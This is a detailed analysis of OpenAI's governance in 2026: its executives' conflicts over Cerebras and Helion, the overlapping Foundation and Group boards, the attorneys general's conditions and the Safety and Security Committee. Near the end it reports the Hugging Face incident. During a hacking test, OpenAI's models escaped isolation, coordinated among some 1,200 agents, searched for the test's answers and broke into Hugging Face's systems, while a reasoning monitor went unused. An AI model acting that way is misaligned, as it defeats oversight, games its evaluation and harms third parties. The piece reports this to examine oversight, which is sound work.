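The public record does not show who negotiated the Cerebras deal for OpenAI, whether Altman and D'Angelo stayed out of the vote, or whether anyone independent compared the price with other suppliers' offers. Molo asked Altman about the deal in court, but Reuters reported no recusal from it. Altman and D'Angelo are the only directors at the time who are known to have held Cerebras shares, so the other directors could have approved the deal under section 144 of Delaware's corporation law, which protects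 conflicted deals that informed and disinterested directors approve.

### The Helion agreement and the larger proposals

Helion is trying to build the world's first fusion power plant and has no revenue. Altman was friends with its founders and first invested in 2015. He invested another $375 million in 2021, according to a House Oversight Committee letter to him (2026). He chaired Helion's board until recently, Axios reported. Molo put Altman's stake at about a third of the company, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

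In late 2022 Altman asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion, and he testified that he had vouched for it as a good deal. The companies signed an agreement on future electricity supplies in 2024. Altman said he did not sign it and was recused at both companies. But he had already recommended Helion to the directors who would supervise the deal, so his recusal could not undo his earlier influence on the choice of partner.

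Altman left Helion's board in March 2026, while OpenAI and Helion were discussing a larger deal. He no longer had a director's duty to Helion, and the two companies no longer shared a director. He still had a conflict of interest because he kept his shares and would benefit from a higher price for Helion's power.

Altman also proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, according to press reports that the House Oversight Committee cites. The deal would have raised Helion's valuation from $5.4 billion to roughly $35 billion. At the earlier valuation, Altman's $1.7 billion stake was about 31% of the company. The same percentage would have been worth about $11 billion at the new valuation. The deal could therefore have added around $9 billion to his wealth on paper, although he could not necessarily have sold his shares at that price.

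The proposal unnerved some OpenAI employees, who avoided an internal chat channel about it because they feared their comments might end up in court. Their reluctance matters because recusal depends on colleagues being willing to examine a deal and object to it, even though the chief executive who leaves the room still decides their promotions and pay.

Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a hostile Chinese digest of American press reports, describes the 2024 power agreement as non-binding and states that OpenAI dropped the $500 million investment after strong internal objections. It also reports that Thrive Capital, a major investor in OpenAI, invested in Helion in June 2026 at a valuation of $15.5 billion. If so, Thrive invested at less than half the valuation Altman had proposed for OpenAI's investment. Thrive was not a fully independent judge of Helion's value, however, since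 a contract between Helion and OpenAI could benefit both of its investments.

An independent valuation would be more useful for Helion than for Cerebras, because nobody sells fusion power yet and there is no market price. None is public. The charity's tax return may not help either, because Altman's reported stake in Helion is just below the 35% threshold in the return's question about insiders' companies.

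### Greg Brockman's investments and his tie to Altman

If Altman steps aside from negotiations, Brockman, OpenAI's president, is an obvious person to take over. Brockman testified that he had invested in Cerebras, Helion and the computing provider CoreWeave, all of which signed major partnerships with OpenAI, according to *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. He also holds $471 million in Stripe shares, according to AllMind's *5 things you missed as Greg Brockman took the stand*. Together, he and Altman have about $1.1 billion in Stripe.

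Brockman also has a financial tie to Altman. In OpenAI's early days, Altman compensated him with a stake worth $10 million in Altman's family office, the firm that manages Altman's personal investments. Jared Birchall, who ran Musk's family office, wrote to Musk that Brockman might have "a greater allegiance to Sam as a result". Asked in court whether he was loyal to Altman, Brockman replied, "I don't know I would say it quite like that", American Bazaar reports. Brockman and Altman had told Musk about the arrangement when he asked in 2017.

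Brockman's stake in OpenAI is worth nearly $30 billion, about 3.5% of the company's $850 billion valuation, which gives him a much stronger interest than Altman in getting good terms for OpenAI. If OpenAI overpaid Cerebras by $1 billion, Brockman would lose around $35 million on his OpenAI shares and gain less than $500,000 on his Cerebras shares, so he has good reason to bargain hard with Cerebras. The same calculation is impossible for Helion because the size of his stake there is not public. His OpenAI shares give him a reason to protect investors' money, but also a reason to put that money ahead of the charity's mission.

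### Directors who run OpenAI's customers

Bret Taylor chairs the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. He is also chief executive of Sierra, which sells AI agents for customer service. The advocacy site *OpenAI Report Card* lists Sierra as an OpenAI "Frontier Partner".

*OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that two more chief executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July 2026. Vélez founded and runs Nubank, a Latin American digital bank, and Vince runs BNY, an American bank that holds securities for other institutions. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI profiles both banks as customers on its website.

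These interlocks differ from Altman's investments because each director owes a duty to another company as its chief executive. Recusal can deal with Vélez's and Vince's ties fairly well, since a contract with one bank is a small part of the OpenAI board's work. A large bank also buys many things besides AI, so OpenAI's general decisions on prices and new products are unlikely to determine how well the bank does.

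Taylor's position is harder to handle through recusal. Sierra sells AI agents, so it has an interest in what OpenAI charges for its models, who gets early access to them, and whether OpenAI sells competing agents. He would have to step out of discussions about strategy as well as those about Sierra. As chair, he is also one of the people the board would normally rely on to manage Altman's conflicts.

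None of this shows that Taylor, Vélez or Vince has favoured his own company. The board itself has the authority to decide whether ties like these compromise a director's independence.

### OpenAI's defence and its conflict policy

Altman testified that he had disclosed all his conflicts and had stepped out of deals where necessary, The Mendocino Voice reports. When Molo accused him of an "obvious conflict" in leading the talks with Reddit, Altman replied, "We decided that the board would approve any final terms." He added that other people had been in the room with him and called the arrangement "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal".

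That stretches the meaning of recusal, because by his own account Altman took part in the negotiations and left only the final decision to the board. Board approval can satisfy section 144, but directors who see only the finished terms cannot easily tell whether another negotiator would have got better ones. *Weinberger* suggested using an independent negotiating committee, which would avoid this problem.

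OpenAI can also argue that its leaders' connections are useful. Altman knew the founders of a fusion company years before AI developers began looking for enormous amounts of electricity. Dina reports that Taylor said Vélez and Vince would bring useful experience as OpenAI gained customers worldwide. A board that excluded everyone with a tie to AI or its customers might understand too little to challenge the executives. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 suffered from inexperience.

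This is a better argument for directors who run companies that buy from OpenAI than for executives who own stakes in its suppliers. Vélez knows how a bank uses AI because he runs one. Altman would know just as much about fusion if he sold his Helion shares. With more than 400 holdings, he could hardly have avoided every overlap with OpenAI's business, but he could sell his stake in a company before OpenAI started negotiating with it.

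How well disclosure works depends on who receives it and what they do with it. According to news reports quoted by the House Oversight Committee, the directors who dismissed Altman had been troubled by how little they knew about his investments. Their successors set up an audit committee to review conflicts involving directors and officers, including Altman. This would be a real improvement if the committee learns of deals early and can choose the negotiators, but OpenAI did not disclose whether either is the case.

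The attorneys general's conditions require OpenAI to have robust conflict of interest policies and OpenAI Group to have an audit and risk committee of independent directors. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to reveal which directors it counts as independent, by what standard, and who sits on that committee. Without this information, the public cannot know whether D'Angelo, for example, could have reviewed the Cerebras contract while owning Cerebras shares.

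Cerebras is a useful comparison because it had to describe its policy on related-party deals when it sold shares to the public. Directors, executives and large shareholders need the audit committee's consent before they or their affiliates do business with Cerebras, and any such deal above $120,000 must go to the committee for review. The committee considers whether the terms are commercially reasonable and how large the person's interest is. If its members have a conflict, other independent directors decide. Because the policy is published, outsiders can see who must approve a deal and what they must examine, though this does not guarantee good decisions. Cerebras adopted the policy only after it had made the deals described in its prospectus.

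### The House inquiry and the letter to the SEC

On May 8, 2026, James Comer, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman that the committee was investigating conflicts of interest when nonprofits' money goes into startups and other companies. It wanted to know whether such investments artificially raise the value of companies in which an executive or director has a stake. Comer asked for OpenAI's conflict of interest policies since 2015 and a briefing on its audit committee by May 22.

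The letter relied on press reports and court testimony and made no finding against Altman. Comer wrote that the results could inform legislation on nonprofits' conflicts of interest and audits. The committee does not appear to have published any findings or OpenAI's answers since.

Four days later, ten Republican state attorneys general, led by Austin Knudsen of Montana, asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, to give OpenAI's filings extra scrutiny before the company sold shares to the public. Their letter alleged that Altman had "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest", according to the West Virginia Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. They were concerned about investors rather than OpenAI's charitable mission. State pension funds would probably be "forced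 buyers" of OpenAI's stock because they invest in pooled funds that would include it, as Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) explains.

The SEC declined to comment and has announced no action in response to the letter. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for a public offering in June. Because the filing was confidential, any questions the SEC has asked about Altman's investments may not be public yet. The investigation by the 42 attorneys general is separate and concerns user safety, data practices and child protection.

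If OpenAI went public, its prospectus would have to describe recent deals in which its directors and executives had a material interest. A large deal with Helion would be hard to leave out while Altman owns about a third of Helion. His stake in Cerebras might be too small to count as material.

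## OpenAI's two boards since October 2025

Until October 2025, the nonprofit's board governed all of OpenAI. Since then, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group have each had their own board, but nine people sit on both, including Sam Altman and the directors whose companies are OpenAI's customers.

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed that a PBC run the business while the charity worked on health care, education and science. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the charity would have had no more say over the company than any other minority shareholder. OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025 after what the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) calls "engagement and prompting" by the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta. The restructuring that took effect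 on October 28, 2025 kept the charity in control.

### Shares, warrant and control

The restructuring abolished the 2019 caps on investors' returns and the Foundation's claim to any returns above them. The Foundation instead received ordinary shares amounting to 26% of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

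Critics thought the Foundation got too little from the restructuring. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* cites the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who argued that a fair deal would have left the Foundation with more than half the shares, because it was giving up a claim on profits that could run to trillions. OpenAI replies that independent financial advisers guided the board, which approved the terms unanimously, and that the Foundation also received a warrant. Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis as its own adviser. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, still object that no independent appraiser confirmed the price.

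Outsiders could not check the price when Not For Private Gain reviewed the deal in November 2025, because OpenAI had not disclosed the details of its profit caps or the number of shares the warrant covered. Seven of the eight directors who accepted the terms for the charity also took seats on OpenAI Group's board, which made the attorneys general's separate review more important.

A warrant is a right to receive shares later on set terms. The Foundation's warrant pays out only if OpenAI Group's share price is more than ten times its 2025 level when the warrant's 15-year term ends in 2040. The company was worth about $500 billion in 2025, so the shares that existed then would have to be worth more than $5 trillion. If the price passes that level earlier but falls back below it by 2040, the Foundation gets nothing. The further the price is above that level at the end of the term, the more shares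 the Foundation gets.

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through OpenAI's Class N shares, which only the Foundation holds, rather than through its stake or warrant. These shares let it appoint every director of OpenAI Group and remove any of them. (Anthropic's Class N shares are unrelated and carry no vote.) Aguilar and Bracy point out that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% stake and still choose the board. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, sell material assets, or issue more Class N shares. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares.

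OpenAI Group's stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though stockholders other than the Foundation may remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, or three directors on a board of nine. The Foundation's 26% stake was too small to block a removal alone, but if the rule counts all shares, holders of about 90% of the other shares would have had to vote together to remove a director without the Foundation's support. Not For Private Gain estimates that a large share issue in March 2026 may have cut the Foundation's stake to about 22%, which would lower the 90% figure to about 86%. Stockholders could therefore remove directors for putting the mission first, but the Foundation would appoint the replacements.

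OpenAI has also made it harder to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. In 2023 a simple majority of the charity's board was enough. Bylaws adopted in October 2025 require two-thirds of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025*, which reports an analysis by the Columbia law professor David Schizer for the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI Group now has eight such directors, so dismissing Altman takes six votes and any three directors can block it. The rule also moves the decision from a board that serves only the mission to one that balances the mission against stockholders' returns. The Foundation could avoid the two-thirds requirement by replacing OpenAI Group's directors, but nine of the eleven people voting would be deciding on their own seats or those of close colleagues.

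### The conditions that bear on overlap

The attorneys general accepted the overlap between the boards but set conditions to limit the harm it could do. Under the most important one, directors must consider only the mission when they make decisions on safety and security, so a director who sits on both boards has the same duty on each for those decisions.

The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. It no longer mentions safety. Fortune (2026), which compared the mission statements in OpenAI's filings since 2016, quotes the management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim, who expects this to make it "hard to hold their boards accountable" for safety. The conditions partly make up for the omission, because the mission-only rule refers to safety and security, and OpenAI Group must publish the OpenAI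 Charter, a statement of principles that includes long-term safety. But OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions count as "safety and security", and Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not covering lobbying, where profit and mission can also diverge.

A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent "in the determination of the PBC Board", so the directors judge their own independence, and the result depends on how strict they are. Altman is the only director who works for the company, so the other eight could qualify. But Not For Private Gain counts six of the nine as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. If those ties disqualified them, only Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and the retired general Paul Nakasone would remain, and OpenAI Group would be in breach of the requirement. The board's judgment also determines who may sit on the committees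 for audit and risk, pay, and nominations and governance, whose members must all be independent.

Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training on the duties they owe to each. OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so a company employee helps teach the charity's directors about independence from the company. The training may help directors notice which role they are in, but they cannot learn from it how to vote when the two duties conflict.

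OpenAI Group must also give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, technology and other support it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides, and the company cannot end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent. A charity with few employees could use this right to demand engineers to check the company's work, but most of the directors who would have to make that demand also oversee the company's budget.

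OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which Delaware law does not require of public benefit corporations.

### The number of Foundation-only directors

The attorneys general also required the two boards to differ slightly in membership. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, cannot be a director of OpenAI Group, though he attends its board meetings as an observer. Within a year, a second director also had to serve only on the Foundation's board.

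| Date | Foundation directors | On both boards | Foundation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 28, 2025 | 8 | 7 | 1 (Kolter) |
| July 21, 2026 | 10 | 9 | 1 (Kolter) |
| September 9, 2026 | 11 | 9 | 2 (Kolter and Paul Christiano) |

At first the overlap grew. When the bank executives Vélez and Vince joined both boards in July 2026, the share of Foundation-only directors fell from one in eight to one in ten. The Foundation then appointed Christiano, an AI safety researcher, seven weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this "the bare minimum".

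Christiano's appointment clearly meets Delaware's request for at least two Foundation directors who do not serve on OpenAI Group's board. California's memorandum calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter to serve only on the Foundation's board, and OpenAI had likewise announced that a second Foundation director would "transition" to that role. On a strict reading, this meant that someone who was already on both boards in October 2025 had to leave OpenAI Group's board, but no director did so.

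Even *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile source, accepts that the appointment met the requirement. But a move from one board to the other would have given the Foundation an overseer who knew the company from the inside and reduced the number of dual directors, which stayed at nine when Christiano was added.

Six votes are a majority on the Foundation's board. OpenAI could give Foundation-only directors that majority without recruiting anyone. If four of the nine dual directors left OpenAI Group's board and stayed on the Foundation's, Foundation-only directors would have six votes, and OpenAI Group would still have five directors.

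### A dispute in which all dual directors step aside

OpenAI has reportedly proposed that several AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not said whether its own stake would come from new shares or existing ones, possibly the Foundation's. At OpenAI Group's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, 5% is worth about $43 billion. If the company issued new shares, every shareholder's stake would lose about 5% of its value, and the Foundation would lose between $9 billion and $11 billion. If the Foundation gave up its own shares, it would lose the full $43 billion and the other shareholders would lose nothing.

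If OpenAI Group asked the Foundation to supply the shares, all nine dual directors might recuse themselves because they owe a duty to both sides. The Foundation would then have only two directors left, Kolter and Christiano, and OpenAI Group would have none.

Kolter and Christiano probably could not act as the Foundation's full board. Section 141 of Delaware's corporation law normally sets the quorum, the number of directors who must be present, at a majority of the board, which for the Foundation is six. Bylaws can lower it to one third, which would be four. Because the Foundation is a non-stock corporation, as registration papers from OpenAI (2017) show, its certificate of incorporation can set a still lower number. Without such a clause, two directors are too few.

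The recused directors could attend to make up the quorum without voting. But a resolution normally needs the votes of a majority of the directors present, so two votes out of six would not be enough.

Handing the decision to a committee of Kolter and Christiano, which the full board could do, would solve the problem by letting them act for the Foundation. Section 144 requires at least two directors on such a committee when most of a board has a conflict. Before September 9, 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not sit on both boards, so the Foundation could not have formed the committee without first adding another.

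The dual directors would still have to vote to create the committee and decide what it could settle. They would also influence whether it got its own lawyers. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the Foundation's board currently has separate counsel. If the nine preferred to handle the matter themselves, Kolter and Christiano could object but could not stop them.

OpenAI Group would find it harder to form a committee, because all its directors also sit on the Foundation's board and only the Foundation can appoint one who doesn't. This would matter more to the other shareholders if a deal favoured the Foundation. The company would then have to rely on section 144's other two routes, which are a stockholder vote and proof that the deal is fair.

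### The arguments for and against overlap

OpenAI defends shared directors as a way to ensure that the mission and commercial success "advance together" and to "avoid fragmented governance". Two boards with different members could give the company conflicting instructions or stop communicating with each other. The events of November 2023 offer some support for this argument, since a board that had lost touch with the company's staff could not uphold its decision to fire Sam Altman. Directors who sit on both boards also learn about the business first-hand, whereas Helen Toner, then a director of the nonprofit, learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

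But the need for information does not justify giving the same people a vote on both boards. As an observer, Kolter may attend all of OpenAI Group's board and committee meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. OpenAI could give every Foundation director the same access without making them directors of the company.

The two boards share a mission, but they have the same duties only on safety and security. Separate directors are most useful where the duties differ, such as on a merger, a share sale or a payment from one organisation to the other. The attorneys general nevertheless reserved the first Foundation-only seat for the chair of the safety committee. There was good reason for this, because directors who sit on both boards may be reviewing their own decisions even when the duties are identical.

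The critics mainly object that a board cannot police itself. *Not For Private Gain* argues that if the directors who sit on both boards became loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to appoint and dismiss directors would be "effectively meaningless" as a protection for the mission and would mainly protect the directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. It cites a *Financial Times* report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the charity to fend off a takeover bid by Musk. The charity could still use such a power to protect the mission, but the company's leaders also have their own reason to want it.

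There is no public proof that dual directors have sacrificed the Foundation's interests to the company's. The clearest example of the danger is the Foundation's grant to RAISE US, a nonprofit that will help American workers adapt to AI, which it joined as a founding partner in June 2026. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft are also founding partners, but according to Not For Private Gain, they appeared to contribute through their businesses. If OpenAI Group would otherwise have paid, the Foundation's money saved the company an expense. However, the grant also fits the Foundation's programme on jobs, so a wholly separate board might have approved it too.

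The same problem could affect the Foundation's grants for what it calls AI resilience. A director who sits on both boards has a reason to prefer courses that teach people to use ChatGPT, which could bring OpenAI customers, over research that finds faults in its models, which could reduce its sales. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who leads this programme, knows the technology well, but he would be judging proposals to look for flaws in his former colleagues' work.

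Not For Private Gain also argues that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when caution would be better for the public, and that this could bias decisions about releasing models. Because the payout depends on the share price in 2040, the warrant rewards risk more than speed. Suppose a cautious strategy would certainly multiply the share price by eight, while a bold one had an even chance of multiplying it by sixteen or making the shares worthless. The Foundation's ordinary shares would have the same average value either way, but the warrant would pay nothing under the cautious strategy and have an even chance of a large payout under the bold one.

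Adding directors who serve only on the Foundation's board would not remove this incentive. The warrant enriches the Foundation rather than any director, so these directors could be tempted by it too, perhaps because they think a richer charity could do more good.

### What OpenAI has done so far

In September 2026, shortly before Christiano's appointment, Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the restructuring, published a check of OpenAI's compliance with 20 commitments. It rated OpenAI compliant on five, including keeping the Class N shares with the Foundation and leaving the mission unchanged. For eight more, such as the training of dual directors, there was little evidence either way, and the coalition presumed compliance. It called three "potentially noncompliant": mission-only safety decisions, the independent majority, and resources for the Foundation. The remaining four were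 partly met, uncertain or not yet due. Most of the coalition's doubts concern missing information rather than proven breaches.

The most specific evidence concerns resources. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and the known hires work on grants and general operations. Not For Private Gain found no sign of staff assigned to help the Foundation oversee the company. Under the conditions, the Foundation's board could have demanded such staff from OpenAI Group at no cost. The support agreement between the two is not public, so the board may have done this privately.

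Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked at the Musk trial whether the Foundation had staff for AI safety research. He replied that OpenAI Group does the research and "ensures safety", and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". The Foundation does not do research, but his description leaves out its job of supervising the company.

Christiano's appointment dealt with one of the two commitments that were not yet due. The other is OpenAI Group's first annual report, which does not appear to have come out by early December 2026, more than a month after the restructuring's anniversary. The California memorandum requires reports "at least annually" but sets no date, so OpenAI could argue that the report is not late. Without the report, the public still has no account of how dual directors handle conflicts between their two roles.

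The Foundation had no chief executive in September and does not appear to have named one since. Not For Private Gain wants the role to go to someone independent of OpenAI Group, which would rule out Altman. That person could work on oversight full time, unlike the part-time directors who do it now, and could bring problems to the Foundation's board without having taken part in the company's decisions.

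The Foundation has become the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. Its assets grew from about $14 million at the start of 2025 to about $167 billion at the end, according to a New York Times report on its new tax return, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). OpenAI Group shares made up $140.2 billion of this, and rights to further shares made up the other $26.8 billion. The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), in Chinese, adds that the Foundation has approved $1 billion in grants over the past eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars.

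That $1 billion is about 0.6% of the Foundation's assets at the end of 2025. The 5% payout rule for private foundations does not apply to the Foundation, but if it did, it would require roughly $8 billion a year. A slow start is understandable for an organisation that had almost no staff a year ago, but its directors may also be reluctant to sell shares. Nearly all its wealth is in OpenAI Group, so much larger grants would probably require a sale, and a big one could lower the share price or make other investors nervous. Nine of the eleven people who decide when to sell also have a duty to OpenAI Group.

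This conflict will grow as OpenAI prepares to sell shares to the public. The company now expects to do so in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Before then it wants to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had hoped for $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed less interest than it expected.

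Issuing new shares would reduce the Foundation's percentage of the company without affecting its right to appoint the board. Aguilar and Bracy write that OpenAI would be the first charity of its kind to take a company it controls public, so there is no direct precedent for how new investors will react to that right. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the right will survive the listing. OpenAI Group cannot weaken the Class N shares without the Foundation's written approval, and the Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing. But the Foundation's board would make that decision, and nine of its eleven members also run the company that is going public.

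## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

With so much overlap between the two boards, the attorneys general relied on the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, to keep safety decisions separate from commercial ones. The committee can require OpenAI Group to add safeguards to a model or stop its release.

### The committee's creation and members

OpenAI's board created the committee in May 2024, two weeks after Ilya Sutskever left the company. Bret Taylor chaired it, and the other directors on it were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman. They had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety practices and recommend changes to the full board. Altman was also OpenAI's chief executive, so he was partly judging his own work.

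Altman and Taylor left the committee that September. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who had joined the board a month earlier, became chair, and Paul Nakasone joined D'Angelo and Seligman as a member. The committee also gained authority to delay model releases. In October 2025 the attorneys general required OpenAI to keep the committee, place it under the Foundation and reserve the chair for someone outside OpenAI Group's board.

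They did not apply that rule to the other members. Fortune (2025) reported that the committee had four members just after the restructuring. Kolter was then the only Foundation director who did not also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so the other three must have been dual directors. If nobody left when Paul Christiano joined in September 2026, dual directors still hold three of the five seats.

The conditions partly make up for this. They define safety and security issues to include everything the committee's members do in that role, as Not For Private Gain points out. A dual director on the committee may therefore consider only the mission. This removes the conflict between the director's two duties, but not conflicts from members' outside interests, such as D'Angelo's in Poe, the chatbot platform that offers OpenAI's models.

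### What the committee can require

OpenAI's staff test new models under the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for deciding when a model is safe to release. The framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and calls for stronger safeguards once a model crosses them. The Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of employees, assesses the results and advises OpenAI's leadership.

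The committee oversees this process from outside the company's management. It is responsible for safety and security practices in developing and deploying models. The Foundation is entitled to the information it needs from OpenAI Group, including access to the company's research, models and employees. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release".

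Suppose a model scores just below the threshold for dangerous hacking ability. OpenAI's rules would allow the company to release it with ordinary safeguards, but the committee could still block the release, perhaps because the testers had too little time. This power matters because OpenAI writes the thresholds and can loosen them, which would weaken a committee that could only enforce the company's rules.

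It is less clear whether the committee can stop a training run or an internal test. The conditions mention halting releases, and anything further depends on documents that OpenAI has not published:

- The charity's board set out the committee's scope in a written consent, apparently in September 2024. The attorneys general required the committee's powers to be consistent with earlier practice, so this document may matter as much as the conditions themselves.
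- A contract gives the committee a right of approval over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that this right will survive a stock market listing.
- The support agreement between the Foundation and OpenAI Group covers the staff and technology that the committee could call on.

The Preparedness Framework is public but out of date. According to Not For Private Gain, in September 2026 OpenAI was still using the April 2025 version, which predates the restructuring and omits the committee's power to require safeguards.

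### The delays Kolter described

Most of what the public knows about how the committee has used its powers comes from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. In May 2026, Kolter testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said the committee had asked many other times for information or more data before its final review, which had also delayed the model. He said the company had not pushed back.

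His testimony is good evidence that the committee does more than approve whatever the company proposes. The informal requests may be the more useful tool, because they can delay a release without anyone having to confront the chief executive. But Not For Private Gain still lacked details in September about when and why the committee had used its authority. The absence of pushback could mean that executives accept the committee's decisions, or that it has never asked them to give up much. Executives would accept a short wait for test results much more easily than a six-month delay to a flagship model while competitors released theirs.

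In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, OpenAI rated Astra as its first model with a "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, meaning that, with the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had intended to write safeguards for this level into the Preparedness Framework before any model reached it, but Not For Private Gain found that it had not. The committee therefore had no written standard to hold the company to. OpenAI deployed Astra the same week as the rating, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026, in Chinese), which describes the committee as having the final say on releases.

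Later that month, OpenAI held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes put safety ahead of a launch. It is weaker evidence about the committee, since the company's executives can also withhold a model.

### The Hugging Face incident

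In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with some of their usual safeguards switched off and had meant to keep them isolated from the internet. They escaped, worked together and searched for the answers to the test. California's attorney general is among the officials investigating.

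The table draws on OpenAI's own accounts, including OpenAI (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Events | Committee's known part |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw models communicating with one another and reaching the internet without permission | None known |
| June 27 | On-call staff traced suspicious activity to a hacking test and advised that they did not need to stop it | None known |
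| July 5–7 | Staff opened a security incident, made repairs and resumed testing | None known |
| July 11–13 | The models broke into Hugging Face's systems | None known |
| July 19–21 | OpenAI detected the activity, connected it to Hugging Face and disclosed it | OpenAI was "regularly briefing" the committee on new security controls |
| July 24–28 | OpenAI investigated with outside advisers | OpenAI said the committee was overseeing the review and promised to discuss the results with it |
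| August 26 | OpenAI published its findings | OpenAI said its fixes had gone through its safety governance processes, and named the committee |

The committee's first known involvement came after the break-in. It may have heard about some of the earlier events, but OpenAI's account makes this seem unlikely. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not understand the significance of what another team had seen in May, so they could hardly have explained it to the committee.

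However, OpenAI's executives had received a more general warning. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had emailed top executives, concerned that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The employees said executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. They also said the company added no security measures.

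If this account is right, the executives put a release date ahead of a safety precaution, which is the kind of choice the committee was meant to protect from commercial pressure. The mission-only rule may not have applied to them, because it binds OpenAI Group's directors, and Altman is the only director who works for the company. The rule may not cover a safety decision made below board level unless someone brings it to the board or the committee.

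The committee's power over releases would not have helped either, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. Part-time directors could not be expected to supervise individual tests, but they could have asked whether the company's safeguards covered such tests. OpenAI already had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. The company later concluded that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

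That gap was within the committee's remit, which includes safety practices during development. The committee may not have known about the gap, may have accepted it, or may have asked for a change that came too late.

In response, OpenAI paused some training of its newest models, moved staff to security and safety work, and did not restart its largest training run until August 28. These steps delayed its own work, which is some evidence that the company gave safety priority once the danger was obvious. But OpenAI described "briefing" the committee on the new controls, which sounds more like management keeping the committee informed than the committee giving orders. In September, Not For Private Gain was still asking what action, if any, the committee had taken.

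OpenAI is also writing rules on when staff must escalate a warning and who can stop a test or allow it to resume. The outline in its technical report calls for involving the relevant safety and security teams, but doesn't specify when they must tell the committee. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by September 10, according to 凤凰网. He may have had good reasons for keeping quiet during an investigation, but his silence left the company's statements as the only account of his committee's work.

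### A part-time committee that depends on the company

Kolter told the Associated Press in 2025 that the committee deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", as Fortune reports. These range from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that damage people's mental health. All the members are part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that the committee has its own staff.

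In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 AI agents took part in the unauthorised communication and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Directors with other jobs cannot work through such a record, so they need someone to summarise it. If that person works for OpenAI Group, the company controls what the directors overseeing it learn from the record.

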